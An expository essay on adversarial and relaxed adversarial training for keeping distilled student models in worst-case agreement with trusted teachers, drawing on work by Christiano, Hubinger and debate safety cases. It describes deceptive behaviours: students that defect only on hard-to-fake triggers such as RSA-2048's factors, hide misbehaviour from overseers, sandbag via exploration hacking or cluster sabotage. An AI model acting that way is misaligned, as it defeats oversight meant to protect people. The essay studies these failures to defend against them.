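# Adversarial training and relaxed adversaries for worst-case agreement between a student model and its teacher

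## What it means for a student to agree with its teacher on every input

Knowledge distillation trains one system, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is a fast neural network. The teacher is larger, slower or more expensive, and usually impractical to run every time someone needs an answer. Developers first used distillation to shrink models, but Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, now counts compact language models, tool-using agents and safety models among its products. People who trust the teacher to behave safely would like to trust the student too, but they can't determine from ordinary test scores whether they should. A student can match its teacher on almost every input and still differ on a rare one, and if that difference causes irreversible damage, good average performance doesn't make up for it. Adversarial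 training tries to address this problem by having a person or a program search for inputs on which the student goes wrong, then training the student on them.

Suppose a program plans which valves to open in a chemical plant by simulating thousands of possible futures before each action. The engineers trust its choices, but each one takes a minute and the plant needs a decision every second. So they record what the planner would do in millions of situations and train a network to give the same answers in milliseconds. The planner is the teacher, the network is the student, and an input is everything the controller knows when it chooses an action, including the history so far.

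*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a network with 270 million parameters that learned to predict the evaluations of its teacher, the chess engine Stockfish 16, without searching. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which comes to about 15 billion evaluations, or 8,864 days of computing on a single processor. The network reached grandmaster level in fast games against people and solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles, compared with its teacher's 99.8 percent. A chess master who reviewed its games found occasional tactical mistakes. Ruoss and colleagues also could not rule out that opponents who played it repeatedly would find its weak spots, which an adversary searches for in adversarial training.

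### Kinds of teacher

A search procedure like Stockfish is the cleanest teacher, since the rules of the game define success. The teacher can also be a larger neural network, a human overseer or a panel of human judges. Ziegler, who led adversarial training work at Redwood Research, told Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that good oversight of a single action might mean running an AI system many times or consulting many people. That is practical during training but impractical for every decision afterwards, so the student has to get things right on its own, every time or very nearly.

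Iterated amplification is a proposal for building a teacher that is stronger than any one person. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, have a human split a hard question into subquestions, give each to a copy of the current model, and combine the answers. The human and the copies together are the teacher. The model learns to produce the teacher's final answer directly, and copies of the improved model are used in the next round. The game-playing program AlphaZero improves in a similar loop, with tree search in place of the human, but it has an outside measure of success, winning, that amplification lacks. Hubinger explains in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) that, in the limit of perfect imitation, the model would reproduce an enormous tree of humans consulting one another. The evidence from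 2018 is modest. Christiano and colleagues ran the loop on five toy tasks, such as finding distances in a graph with 64 vertices, and used a hand-written algorithm to split the questions. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the true answers, but the experiment did not test whether people can split up real problems this way.

### Two standards of agreement

Write T(x) and S(x) for the probability distributions over outputs that teacher and student produce on input x. The total variation distance between them is half the sum, over all outputs a, of the gap between the two probabilities:

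D(x) = ½ Σₐ |T(a given x) − S(a given x)|

D runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no output in common. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of outputs. Suppose the planner opens a relief valve with probability 0.70, the network opens it with probability 0.69, and each otherwise waits. Then D is 0.01.

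Average-case agreement means that the expected distance is small for inputs drawn from a stated distribution P:

average of D(x) over x drawn from P ≤ *e*

Worst-case agreement means that the distance stays below the bound on every input in a stated set X:

maximum of D(x) over x in X ≤ *e*

Wang writes the objective of ordinary distillation as an expected discrepancy over the inputs the developers chose for distillation, and notes that this constrains the student only on what they observed. An average discrepancy of one in a million permits total disagreement on a millionth of all inputs, weighted by how often they occur, and perfect agreement elsewhere. A worst-case bound of the same size rules this out, and it implies the same average bound for every distribution on X, including distributions nobody thought of during training. X therefore matters a great deal. The coverage of a method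 is the set of inputs for which it gives evidence or proof of agreement. A test on a thousand recorded situations covers those thousand directly, and a claim about any others requires a further assumption.

Adversarial training aims at the maximum. If θ stands for the student's adjustable parameters, the objective is

minimum over θ of [ maximum over x in X of D(x; θ) ]

The adversary handles the inner maximum by searching for a counterexample, a concrete input on which student and teacher disagree by more than the allowed bound. In the training step, which handles the outer minimum, the engineers run the teacher on that input to get the right output and adjust θ until the student gives it too. The adversary then searches again on the changed student. In practice, no adversary computes the true maximum. The largest disagreement it finds is a lower bound on the largest that exists, and the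 gap between the two is the main difficulty of the approach. Confirming a candidate also requires running the teacher, so a slow teacher makes the search slow.

A variant drops the teacher from the objective and instead uses a detector that flags catastrophic outputs. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a version in which the adversary picks a distribution of inputs that makes a flag as likely as possible, and training then makes it less likely. This has the advantage of ignoring harmless disagreements between student and teacher, but it requires a detector that can recognise a catastrophe. The Center acknowledges that it does not yet know how to build one with the properties it needs.

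### What agreement buys

Suppose the teacher and student differ by at most *e* at every step of a run lasting *H* steps. How much more dangerous can the student be than the teacher?

In the proof, the student and teacher run side by side with shared randomness. For any two distributions at distance *e*, there is a way to draw one output from each so that the draws match with probability 1 − *e*. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), a reinforcement learning paper, describes this as giving both systems the same random seed, so that their choices agree for at least that fraction of seeds. No other way of pairing the draws gives a higher probability of a match, a result *MINT* (2026) includes in its summary of the standard lemmas.

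Start both systems in the same situation. With probability at least 1 − *e* they take the same first action. The environment, on its own shared seed, then responds in the same way, so they face the same second situation, and the argument repeats. The chance that they match all the way through is at least (1 − *e*) to the power *H*. The chance that they part somewhere is therefore at most

1 − (1 − *e*)^*H* ≤ *He*

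*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same inequality for language models, where each step is one piece of text, and allows a different bound at each step.

Let *d* be the probability that the teacher causes a catastrophe during the run. If the student causes a catastrophe in a run where it never disagrees with the teacher, the teacher would cause it too, so this case has probability at most *d*. A catastrophe in a run where they disagree at least once has probability at most *He*. The student's total risk of catastrophe is therefore at most *d* + *He*.

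Over a run of 10,000 steps, a disagreement rate of one in ten thousand per step makes the bound *He* equal to 1, which is uninformative, and even the exact expression gives about 63 percent. A rate of one in a million per step gives an extra risk of up to 1 percent. To keep the extra risk to one in a million, *e* must be 10⁻¹⁰. At one decision per second, the chemical plant completes 10,000 steps in less than three hours. If it runs all year, it goes through about 3,150 such runs, so even with *e* at 10⁻¹⁰, the bound on the extra risk adds up to roughly 0.3 percent a year.

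In general, this bound can't be improved by much, because a student that replaces the teacher's choice with the most destructive one with probability *e* at each step comes very close to it. Most disagreements are far less harmful. Two chess moves may be equally good, for example, and two valve settings equally safe. The match has to be as close as 10⁻¹⁰ because we don't know which disagreements matter. A weaker match could be just as safe if someone could show that the remaining differences were harmless.

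The argument also works under a weaker assumption, because it used the bound on *e* only in situations that both systems had reached together, all of which the teacher reaches by itself. Let *e*(*j*) be the expected distance at step *j* over the teacher's own runs. The chance that the two systems first diverge at step *j* is at most *e*(*j*), because excluding runs that diverged earlier can only lower it. They can first diverge at only one step, so the chance that they ever diverge is the sum of these chances, which is at most *H* times the average of *e*(*j*). *Dual-Frontier* (2026) gives this step explicitly for an agent that plans with a learned model of its surroundings. The same bound, *d* + *He*, therefore holds when *e* is an average measured on the teacher's own states.

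*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) reaches a matching result in terms of reward. It bounds the student's shortfall by the range of possible total reward times the chance of any disagreement during a run. If a run earns 1 for finishing without a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, the range is 1 and the bound equals the chance of any disagreement. The imitation-learning literature often quotes a looser bound that grows as *eH*², cited for example in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020). That bound applies to losses that accumulate at every step, as when a car leaves the road early and is penalized for the rest of the run. A catastrophe counts only once, so the bound grows as *eH* instead.

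### Where the average falls short

In a fixed environment, the engineers need only a very small average disagreement between student and teacher on the planner's own states, not worst-case agreement. Both conditions, a fixed environment and a very small average, are hard to meet.

The average disagreement can rise when the environment changes. When the plant switches to a new feedstock or a technician replaces a sensor, the planner begins to visit situations that were rare or absent in the engineers' recordings. If the new conditions make some situations a thousand times more common, the average disagreement can rise a thousandfold. If they introduce situations that previously had probability zero, the old average places no bound on the new one. People can also cause the change deliberately by searching for inputs that make the system fail, perhaps with more resources than the developers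 used in their own search.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, note that earlier formal results assumed environments that restart, so that no mistake is permanent. In their method, the student maintains a set of plausible models of the teacher, gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it, and hands the decision back to the teacher with the leftover probability. They prove that, with a small exception, events that are very unlikely under the teacher stay unlikely under the student, even if the environment never restarts. In a toy example with about half a million candidate models, the student called on the teacher about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and the harm it was meant to avoid never occurred in 20 runs. The proved bound is much weaker. At the setting they used, it contains a factor of 10⁴², so it exceeds 1 for any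 event of realistic probability. The proof also requires the true teacher to be among the candidates, which they call infeasible in many contexts.

The other obstacle is measuring the failure rate. Certifying a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ by ordinary testing is impractical because it takes on the order of 10¹⁰ samples. Alignment Research Center makes the same point about catastrophes, noting that if they are rare enough, billions of samples might not contain one.

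A failure can also depend on a condition that random sampling will almost never meet. Filan quotes an example in which a model misbehaves only when a standard hash function maps its input to a number that begins with 80 zero bits. A random input satisfies this with a probability of about 10⁻²⁴. According to the passage, such a condition is common enough to turn up in a large deployment. That seems unlikely to happen by chance, though someone who knew the condition could search for a matching input. The example shows that average agreement can be very misleading, because the student would look perfect in every test its developers could practically run, yet anyone with a matching input could make it fail at will.

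### Incompetent and competent failures

The distance D treats all disagreements alike, but they have different causes. Some are failures of competence, in which the student meets a situation unlike its training data and acts erratically. For example, the network might set the valves to senseless positions after a sensor fails. In other cases, the student remains competent but pursues the wrong goal. Suppose the planner aimed to keep the pressure itself safe, but the network learned to keep the pressure gauge in the green band. In training, both goals lead to the same behavior. Once the network gains a way to affect the gauge directly, it can keep the reading green while the tank overheats. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system that performed well in training competently pursues an undesired goal in a new situation. They stress that it can happen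 even when the designers specified the task correctly.

Competent failures are more dangerous if a catastrophe takes many coordinated steps. The Alignment Research Center argues that catastrophic actions are too complex for a system to take by accident, so a system that sometimes chooses them deliberately will take them far more often than one that only makes mistakes. This is plausible for designing a weapon but less so for the plant, where one wrong valve might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

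Failures caused by a hidden aim are also harder to find, because the system could behave well for as long as it judges that it is in training. Ziegler told Filan that such a system might wait for a clear sign that it is in real use, or might misbehave at random, so rarely that training would probably miss it but long use would not. An adversary who can fake the signs of real use has some chance against the first strategy, but only a very low measured failure rate would help against the second. Filan suggested that the system might also steer the world into a condition no one had tested and fail there. Ziegler replied that the steering would already be unacceptable behaviour, which the overseer ought to catch.

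One could therefore tolerate some clumsy errors and focus the search on competent ones. The distinction is less clear, however, when a system slightly misestimates what people want and then optimises hard for that estimate.

### Errors the teacher already has

Agreement cannot lower *d*. A student that matched its teacher on every input would cause catastrophes as often as the teacher, and in the same situations. Faults can also pass to a student through training data that looks harmless. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), students scored higher on a science test when their teachers had trained on its questions, even when the students saw only number sequences the teachers generated. Hidden rules that made a teacher refuse certain inputs passed only weakly through generated text, but much more strongly when the student learned from the teacher's full output scores.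 *Imprinting* (2026) reports that training on a teacher's correct answers to ordinary questions could shift how students decided when an operational goal conflicted with human welfare, and that the direction of the shift depended on the teacher.

A teacher's good traits pass to its students less reliably. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes students that became easier to trick into giving harmful answers after learning from a strong teacher's responses. Cleaning the training data first reduced the damage, and for two models reversed it.

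In iterated amplification, each student becomes part of the next teacher, so any departure from its own teacher becomes an error in the next one. Suppose the human asks *n* subquestions per question and each student stays within *e* of its teacher on every question. By the same counting as before, after *k* further rounds the model can differ from the ideal tree of humans by up to *e*(1 + *n* + *n*² + … + *n*^*k*). With ten subquestions and five further rounds, the multiplier is 111,111, so keeping the final error to one in a million requires an *e* of about 10⁻¹¹. This count is pessimistic because a human combining ten answers may notice that one is wrong.

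## The proposals: searching for bad inputs, then for descriptions of bad situations

Iterated amplification needs students that very rarely depart from their teachers. In February 2018 Paul Christiano, who had devised the scheme, described how engineers might train students that reliable, though he was not sure they could. He thought the difficulty of ensuring good worst-case performance was one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI systems built with roughly the methods then in use might prove impossible. Besides adversarial training, he considered verification, which looks for a proof that no bad inputs exist, and transparency, which means reading the network's internal computation. He thought the three complemented one another.

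### An adversary, an overseer and a student

In Christiano's scheme, engineers train a separate model, the adversary, to propose inputs on which the student might do something catastrophic. They run the student on each input and show the input and output to an overseer, who judges whether the output is catastrophic. If it is, they train the student on that input until its output becomes acceptable, and the adversary resumes searching. If the adversary eventually finds no more inputs that lead to catastrophic outputs, the engineers hope that none remain.

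At the chemical plant, the adversary might propose a history in which a temperature sensor freezes at its last reading while the tank heats up. The student leaves the valves shut because the reading looks normal. The overseer, who has plenty of time to run the slow planner, works out that the tank would burst and adds the case to the training data. As in the Alignment Research Center's variant, the aim is only that the student never gives an output the overseer would recognise as catastrophic, so harmless departures from the planner don't count.

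Christiano's hope depended heavily on the overseer being much smarter than the student. Amplification might supply such an overseer, since many copies of the student working together for hours can examine an action that one copy chose in a second. He suspected that safety researchers were pessimistic about reliability partly because they imagined an overseer checking a system much smarter than itself. The overseer would still need to know why the student acted as it did, which he acknowledged was a research problem in itself.

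He also aimed to eliminate only competent failures, and thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate every clumsy one. He hoped to make the distinction clearer by training students to stay open to correction instead of optimising for a guess at what people want, though he called this highly speculative.

Engineers can also help the adversary by amplifying it, as they do the overseer, or by giving it interpretability tools that show where the student is likely to fail. They can count an attack as successful if it only makes the student *think* in a way that would lead to catastrophe under other conditions. They can also simplify what the student observes, because twelve sensor readings are easier to fake than a video of the plant floor. Verification methods suggest ways to enlarge the set of attacks the adversary may try. Christiano considered letting the adversary alter part of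 the student's internal computation, but only within limits, because an adversary with full control could make any network do anything.

He recognized the main weakness himself, which is that the adversary will probably miss some failures however hard one tests. To illustrate, he supposed that finding the *N*th failure takes 2^*N* seconds of search. A year of searching then finds 24 failures. If the developers deploy a million copies of the student for a year, and each copy meets new situations as fast as the adversary could propose them, the copies run into 44 failures, including 20 that the student was never trained on. Doubling the adversary's search time finds only one more. The exponential is an assumption, but if it is even roughly right, more searching cannot close the gap. The help given to the adversary has to slow the rate at which the search gets harder.

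### Guarantees and cost

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that any of this would provide a guarantee. Adversarial training succeeds only if the adversary finds every way the student can fail, because a single missed failure could cause a catastrophe. Shah thought a well-informed adversary might find them all, but it seemed very hard to him to know that it had.

Verification needs a specification of correct behaviour, which nobody can write down for the cases that matter. Christiano had suggested using a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the specification, so that verification would turn a slow reliable model into a fast reliable one. Shah objected that most verification methods assume fast and unlimited access to the specification, whereas consulting this one would take a great deal of computation.

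Christiano answered that a specification faster than the student would not help much, because the verifier has to analyse the student anyway. If the specification takes somewhat more compute to run than the student, verification should take somewhat more too. Shah conceded the point but suspected that a worst-case guarantee would take orders of magnitude more queries than training, and that the ratio would worsen in more complex environments. Christiano was not convinced that this holds in general. The property to be verified might be easy to satisfy, for instance if every network has a close neighbour with that property, while the task itself takes up nearly all of the network's capacity. Verification might then add little to the total compute. Shah agreed that the compute required was not a clear obstruction.

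They also discussed how much one can learn by watching a network on its training data. Christiano had argued that a network needs intelligent machinery to fail competently, and that training makes a part of the network intelligent only if that part does something during training. A part that will later pursue the wrong goal should therefore already be active during training, and someone who could read the network's internals well enough could notice it. Shah first thought this argument assumed that networks do not generalise beyond their training data, but he accepted Christiano's clarification that it assumes only that the intelligence comes from training. Shah still expected transparency to add safety without guaranteeing it, because nobody could show that the tools revealed every failure in a form people understand. Christiano's replies did not address this point or how anyone would know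 that the adversary had finished.

### Triggers the adversary cannot produce

An adversary that has to produce a concrete input cannot trigger some failures. Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge, whose two large prime factors nobody has made public. Suppose the student behaves well unless its input contains those factors, in which case it does something catastrophic. The student can check for them with one multiplication, but the adversary would have to factor RSA-2048 to produce them. The adversary could read the student's code, understand exactly what the student will do, and still have no counterexample to train on. If someone publishes the factors years later, the student will eventually read them and fail catastrophically.

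Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* describes how Eric Lu, an engineer, factored the 260-digit RSA-260 in September 2026. It was the largest number from the challenge list that anyone had factored. Anyone with a calculator that handles long numbers could confirm his answer by division. *New RSA number factored* estimates that RSA-260 offers 74 bits of security and a 2048-bit number, such as RSA-2048, offers 107. Each bit doubles the effort, so the 33-bit difference means RSA-2048 would take about 8.6 billion times as much work to factor.

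Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) generalises the example to any trigger that is easier to check than to produce. One such trigger is the year 2030. An adversary can easily type the date, but a student that also looks for other signs of 2030, such as that year's news, is much harder to fool. Another trigger is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. RSA-2048 has factors, so an adversary can at least prove that the bad input exists. In 2019 nobody could do that for the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody knew whether it had a proof.

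Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November 2026, which he had found working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers. An input with Hubinger's trigger can therefore now occur, although a student would probably need a checking program to recognise so long a proof. An adversary can now copy the proof into a test as well, but too late for a student that developers trained and released a month before the proof appeared. For a stricter version of the hash trigger that Filan quoted, nobody has proved that a matching input exists, though cryptographers strongly conjecture that the hash function SHA-512 maps some input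 to all zeros.

These examples are artificial, and it is hard to see why ordinary training would produce a student that checks for the factors of RSA-2048. The worry is about the kind of student Ziegler described, which waits for a clear sign that it is in real use. Such a student would do best to wait for a sign that its developers can't fake.

### Descriptions in place of inputs

Christiano's answer was to let the adversary describe the bad situation instead of constructing it. The description "The input contains the factors of RSA-2048" is clear, and an overseer who can see how the student works can judge what the student would do if it were true. Such a description is called a pseudo-input. Letting the adversary propose pseudo-inputs as well as real inputs relaxes its task, so the method is called relaxed adversarial training.

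Christiano set two conditions on pseudo-inputs: it must remain easy enough for the student to behave acceptably on all of them, and it must be easy for the adversary to find a bad one if any exist. These conditions are in tension, because every description added to the allowed set helps the adversary but also gives the student another way to fail. For example, "an input that contains X" is a fair description, but "a distribution over inputs that would make the student want to kill everyone" is unfair because it includes the misbehaviour, so no student could pass.

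Hubinger turned this into a formal procedure. He asks for *acceptable* behaviour, a notion he takes from Christiano, rather than agreement with a teacher. He defines acceptability by two requirements. People should be happy with a student that always behaves acceptably and performs well on average, and requiring acceptability should not make a hard problem much harder. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is doing nothing of interest.

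Let *M* be the student, a function from situations *x* to actions, and let Amp(*M*) be its amplified version, for example a human who can consult *M* as often as needed. In the terms of iterated amplification, Amp(*M*) is the teacher. Hubinger gives it two further jobs by asking it questions. As the adversary, it names a pseudo-input α:

Adv(*M*) = Amp(*M*)'s answer to "On which pseudo-input is *M* particularly likely to act unacceptably?"

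As the checker, it answers yes (1) or no (0):

C(*M*, α) = Amp(*M*)'s answer to "Is *M* unacceptable on α?"

The first penalty is the checker's verdict on the adversary's proposal:

L(*M*) = C(*M*, Adv(*M*))

Training pushes this quantity towards zero alongside the ordinary objective. One drawback is that someone has to rule out the unfair descriptions by hand. Another is that a far-fetched situation counts as much as one that will actually arise.

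Hubinger therefore treats a pseudo-input as a predicate, a statement α(*x*) that is true of some inputs and false of others. "The input contains the factors of RSA-2048" is true of the inputs that contain them. Let *x* be an input drawn from the distribution the student will meet in use, and let C(*M*, *x*) now mean that *M* acts unacceptably on *x*. He approximates the overall chance of unacceptable behaviour as

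P(C(*M*, *x*)) ≈ maximum over α of [ P(α(*x*)) × P(C(*M*, *x*) given α(*x*)) ]

Nobody knows these probabilities, so the amplified student estimates them. Write P_M(A given B) for its answer to "What is the probability of A conditional on B?" With α chosen by the adversary, so that α = Adv(*M*), the new penalty is

L(*M*) = P_M(α(*x*)) × P_M(C(*M*, *x*) given α(*x*))

Some of these questions are about mathematical facts, and ordinary probability theory does not assign degrees of belief to such facts. Hubinger suggests instead asking how much you would pay for a contract that returns one dollar if A and B are both true and refunds your money if B is false.

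Suppose the adversary at the plant describes a situation in which the network's own actions can move the pressure gauge without changing the pressure. The overseer estimates that this will be true of 2 percent of the inputs the network receives. She examines the network, finds signs that it tracks the gauge and not the pressure, and puts the chance of an unacceptable action in that situation at one half. The penalty is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. Nobody had to write down the thousands of sensor readings in a real input of this kind.

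Weighting by probability also solves the problem of unfair descriptions. "An input on which the network destroys the plant" is true of almost no inputs if the network is safe, so its probability is close to zero, and so is the penalty. But the weighting also makes the penalty for a rare trigger very small. If the overseer thinks that one input in a billion will contain the factors of RSA-2048, the penalty is only 10⁻⁹ even if the overseer is certain that the network would behave unacceptably on such an input. The engineers would have to scale the penalty up greatly for it to influence training.

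### What the product measures

The overall risk splits into two parts, according to whether the input fits the description:

P(C) = P(α) × P(C given α) + P(not α) × P(C given not α)

The product in Hubinger's penalty is the first part. Because the second part cannot be negative, the product for true probabilities is a lower bound on the risk for any description the adversary picks, and so is the maximum over all descriptions. If the plant network also has a 0.001 chance of acting unacceptably in every other situation, its total risk is 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.01098, slightly more than the product, 0.01.

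The bound is loose when the risk is spread over many situations. Suppose a thousand separate situations each contribute 0.00001 to the risk. The total risk is 0.01, but the best description of a single situation scores only 0.00001. A description that joins all thousand with "or" would score the full 0.01, if the rules allow one that long and the adversary can find it.

Hubinger wrote that the approximation is exact if and only if some allowed description is true of exactly the inputs on which the student misbehaves. A reader pointed out that this condition is stricter than necessary. The product equals the risk whenever the second part is zero, which means that all the misbehaviour occurs on inputs that fit the description, even if the description also fits inputs on which the student behaves well.

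The predicate "any input" meets this condition trivially. Its first factor is 1 and its second is the overall risk, so the product is exact, but the overseer still has to estimate that risk directly, even if it is as small as 10⁻¹⁰. At the opposite extreme, the predicate "an input on which *M* acts unacceptably" also gives an exact product, but she has to estimate the same risk as the first factor, since the second is 1.

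A useful description lies in between and splits one hard estimate into two easier ones. A risk of 10⁻¹⁰ might come from a situation that arises once in a billion inputs and goes wrong one time in ten. The overseer could use maintenance records and physics to estimate how often the situation arises. If she can simulate it, she could run a few hundred trials to estimate roughly how often it goes wrong. She can't simulate the RSA trigger, so she has to work out how often it goes wrong from the student's internals.

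Hubinger asks whether the adversary is needed, since the overseer could estimate the overall risk itself. He gives two reasons to keep it. The engineers can restrict which descriptions are allowed so that the adversary has to present its case in a form that is easy to check, and they can train it directly by rewarding it for convincing the overseer. He suggests using the second factor alone as the reward, but the full product seems better, because an adversary trained on the second factor alone would not be rewarded for choosing likely situations over absurd ones.

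All of this holds for true probabilities, but the penalty uses the overseer's estimates. If she overestimates either factor, the product can exceed the real risk, and an adversary that searches for the highest score will tend to find the descriptions whose risk she overestimates. Underestimates are more dangerous, because the student then passes when it shouldn't.

### Who checks the checker

Amp(*M*) supplies the adversary, the checker and the probability estimates, so the student largely supervises itself. Hubinger distinguishes two resulting problems. The recursion problem is that if *M* is already untrustworthy, Amp(*M*) may be untrustworthy too. The oversight problem is that even a trustworthy Amp(*M*) must be able to find and correct what is wrong with *M*.

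Hubinger's approach to recursion is to have an older, trusted version of the student do the checking, with humans involved at least at the start. The procedure only needs to work for the students that training actually passes through. Suppose version 100 is trustworthy, and a student needs at least nine more training steps before it could deceive the amplified version 100. At step 108, the engineers have the amplified version 100 examine versions 101 to 108. A binary search finds the step at which unacceptable behaviour first appeared in about three checks, and the engineers retrain from just before it. This search works only if a fault persists once it appears. The engineers also need to know how many steps it would take before a student could deceive the checker, and Hubinger gives no way of measuring this.

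For oversight to succeed, four things must hold:

- When the overseer puts the risk below a threshold, it really is below it.
- For any student whose risk is above the threshold, some description exists that would convince the overseer of this.
- The adversary can find that description without too much difficulty.
- Training can find, also without too much difficulty, a good student that the overseer can confidently recognise as good.

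The first condition requires the overseer to understand the conditions of deployment and to estimate what the student would do in situations that nobody can sample. Hubinger replies that a condition the student can't test can't affect its behaviour, so the overseer may ignore it, and that the amplified student should know whatever the student knows about the conditions it does test. That last step is doubtful, because a network can react reliably to a trigger without being able to report it, and a human who asks the network questions would then learn nothing about the trigger.

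The second and third conditions are easier to meet if the overseer is suspicious by default. She can then reject a student she doesn't understand, given any plausible story about how it might go wrong, without proving that it is bad. But this makes the fourth condition harder to meet, because she will also reject a perfectly safe student if it is opaque. Hubinger considers the fourth condition the most critical, and I agree with the order of difficulty he implies, because rejecting everything is easy and nobody has shown that a capable network can be transparent enough to pass.

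The proposal therefore depends on tools for reading a network's internals, and Hubinger writes that it has little chance of working without adequate ones. He sees three ways to get them: inspecting the finished network, rewarding transparency during training, and building the network so that its parts are easier to read. Ideally the overseer could then see the student's world model, its objective, the factors that most affect its decisions, and what it would do in situations nobody can construct. One of his schemes puts the world model, the search procedure and the objective in separate parts of the network, so that the overseer can check the objective directly. Shah doubted that this was practical, because he expected intelligent systems to work in many ways that do not divide up so neatly.

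Even an overseer who correctly reads the student's current aims could miss some failures. A student might be honest only because it has not yet thought or learned enough to see an advantage in deception. It might run its own learning process that produces something unsafe. Or it might contain a copy of the overseer's standard and use it to work out when misbehaviour would go unnoticed.

### Training a student to hide

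The penalty itself may cause harm. One reader objected that it trains the student to *look* acceptable to the overseer. The easiest way to do that may be to become acceptable, but it may also be to hide the bad behaviour better. In that case, the engineers have trained the student to deceive them and can no longer rely on the overseer to detect the deception.

Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the check has to work only until a student becomes deceptive. Before then, the student isn't trying to fool the overseer, so the danger is ordinary overfitting, in which training exploits accidental flaws in the measure. He thought that problem was solvable. He hoped to use the penalty to enforce some simple property that rules out deception and is easy to verify. He suggested myopia, meaning that the student optimizes only for its immediate task and gains nothing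 by behaving well now in order to act differently later.

The reply works only if the check catches the first step towards deception every time. Christiano had been more cautious in 2018, warning that repeated training against what transparency tools reveal might leave only the failures people can't understand. He thought a team with any doubts about its methods should treat even one potentially catastrophic failure found this way as a near miss and seriously rework the project, instead of training the failure away and carrying on.

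### Bad contexts and debate

Hubinger's post is a conceptual argument and reports no experiment on a neural network. Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025), researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, posed the question more concretely in *Eliciting bad contexts*. They imagine a model that behaves innocently in one context but in some sense "knows" of a related context in which it would lie or insert a flaw into code. The task is to find the second context, given the first. Anyone can confirm a success by running the model and looking at the output, but the search presumably needs access to the model's internals. They wrote that none of the methods they had in mind "work yet, alas".

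This is the unrelaxed problem again, since the adversary must produce an actual string. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that constructing a bad context could be harder for a model than knowing that one exists, as in the RSA-2048 case. They think such cases are a small part of the problem in practice, and that solving only the others would remove much of the risk. It is less clear whether models know their bad contexts at all. One commenter expected a model to decide whether to misbehave by reasoning about its current situation, rather than carry a list of situations in which it would misbehave.

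Another commenter made the more basic objection that enough optimisation of the input can make a language model say almost anything. By the estimate he cited, someone who controls the vector at a single input position can dictate about 124 output tokens half the time. Every model therefore fails if any string that produces bad output counts. The reply was that a model can still be unlikely to misbehave on inputs that nobody designed to break it, although this is hard to define precisely. Hubinger's first factor offers one way to define it, because it gives almost no weight to strings that would never occur in use. It does not help against people who deliberately search for such strings, because the strings then do occur in use.

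A commenter suggested restricting the search to plausible text. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for methods that do something similar. They edit a prompt so that it triggers a chosen behaviour or internal feature but still reads fluently. The team also built two improved versions of an existing method that uses the model's gradients to choose edits. One version adds help from a language model, and the other adds help from a model that fills in gaps in text. Both did well at balancing fluency against success. This is progress for testers who already know which behaviour to look for, but it leaves open how to find a behaviour that nobody has thought of.

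*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) also considers bad contexts. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use, in this case an AI agent that does research for an AI company inside an offline data centre. In training, two AI systems debate whether an answer is right, and a simulated human judge decides who wins. Ideally, the debate would explore every argument and counterargument, and the judge would rule on each branch. That would take far too much computation, so debate training aims to reproduce the answers with much less. In the terms used here, the full tree of arguments is the teacher and the trained agent is the student.

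The training fails if a debater deliberately avoids a winning argument so that training never reinforces it, which is called exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues therefore require an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the debaters are not passing up substantial reward. If a method can find a bad context, meaning one in which a debater would make a counterargument it otherwise never makes, the developers have caught the debater holding back and may be able to train on the result. Buhl and colleagues also suggest freezing one debater while training its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, it was probably not holding back.

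One attraction of this approach is that developers do not have to define scheming or prove its absence. They only have to show that the student's score on a known objective is close to the best possible, but they do not know how to do this. Buhl and colleagues call the missing guarantee a major gap and do not think anyone could currently make a strong safety argument from the sketch.

Even with the guarantee, the sketch would bound only the average error rate. It relies on retraining the agent throughout its use and on a setting in which serious harm takes many bad actions. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, the error rate is one in a thousand, and sabotage takes 100 bad actions, so the expected number of bad actions is 10. If errors are independent, reaching 100 is practically impossible. But an agent that chooses when to err could behave perfectly in nine runs out of ten and commit 100 bad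 actions in the tenth, with the same average. Buhl and colleagues assume that each error is as harmful as it can be, and they reset the data centre between runs to limit coordination, but a bound on the average does not prevent errors from clustering within a run.

They acknowledge that the argument fails where a single action can be catastrophic, because retraining comes too late. For such settings, they hope that a method for finding bad contexts could also generate training data so close to real use that the student would meet little that was new. Another hope is that the student could propose many candidate actions and debate them before carrying any out. They say they are far from confident in either approach.

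## Experiments in which the teacher is a neural network

When the teacher and the student are both neural networks, an experimenter can measure their disagreement exactly on any input. The teacher produces a full probability distribution in a fraction of a second, so the experimenter doesn't have to wait for a planner or decide whether an output was acceptable. Both networks are also differentiable, so the experimenter can calculate how a small change to any part of the input would shift each output, and use these gradients to search for inputs with larger disagreement. A search that fails under these conditions is unlikely to do better against a teacher that takes a minute per answer. Nearly all the experiments use image classifiers, which assign a small picture to one of a fixed list of classes.

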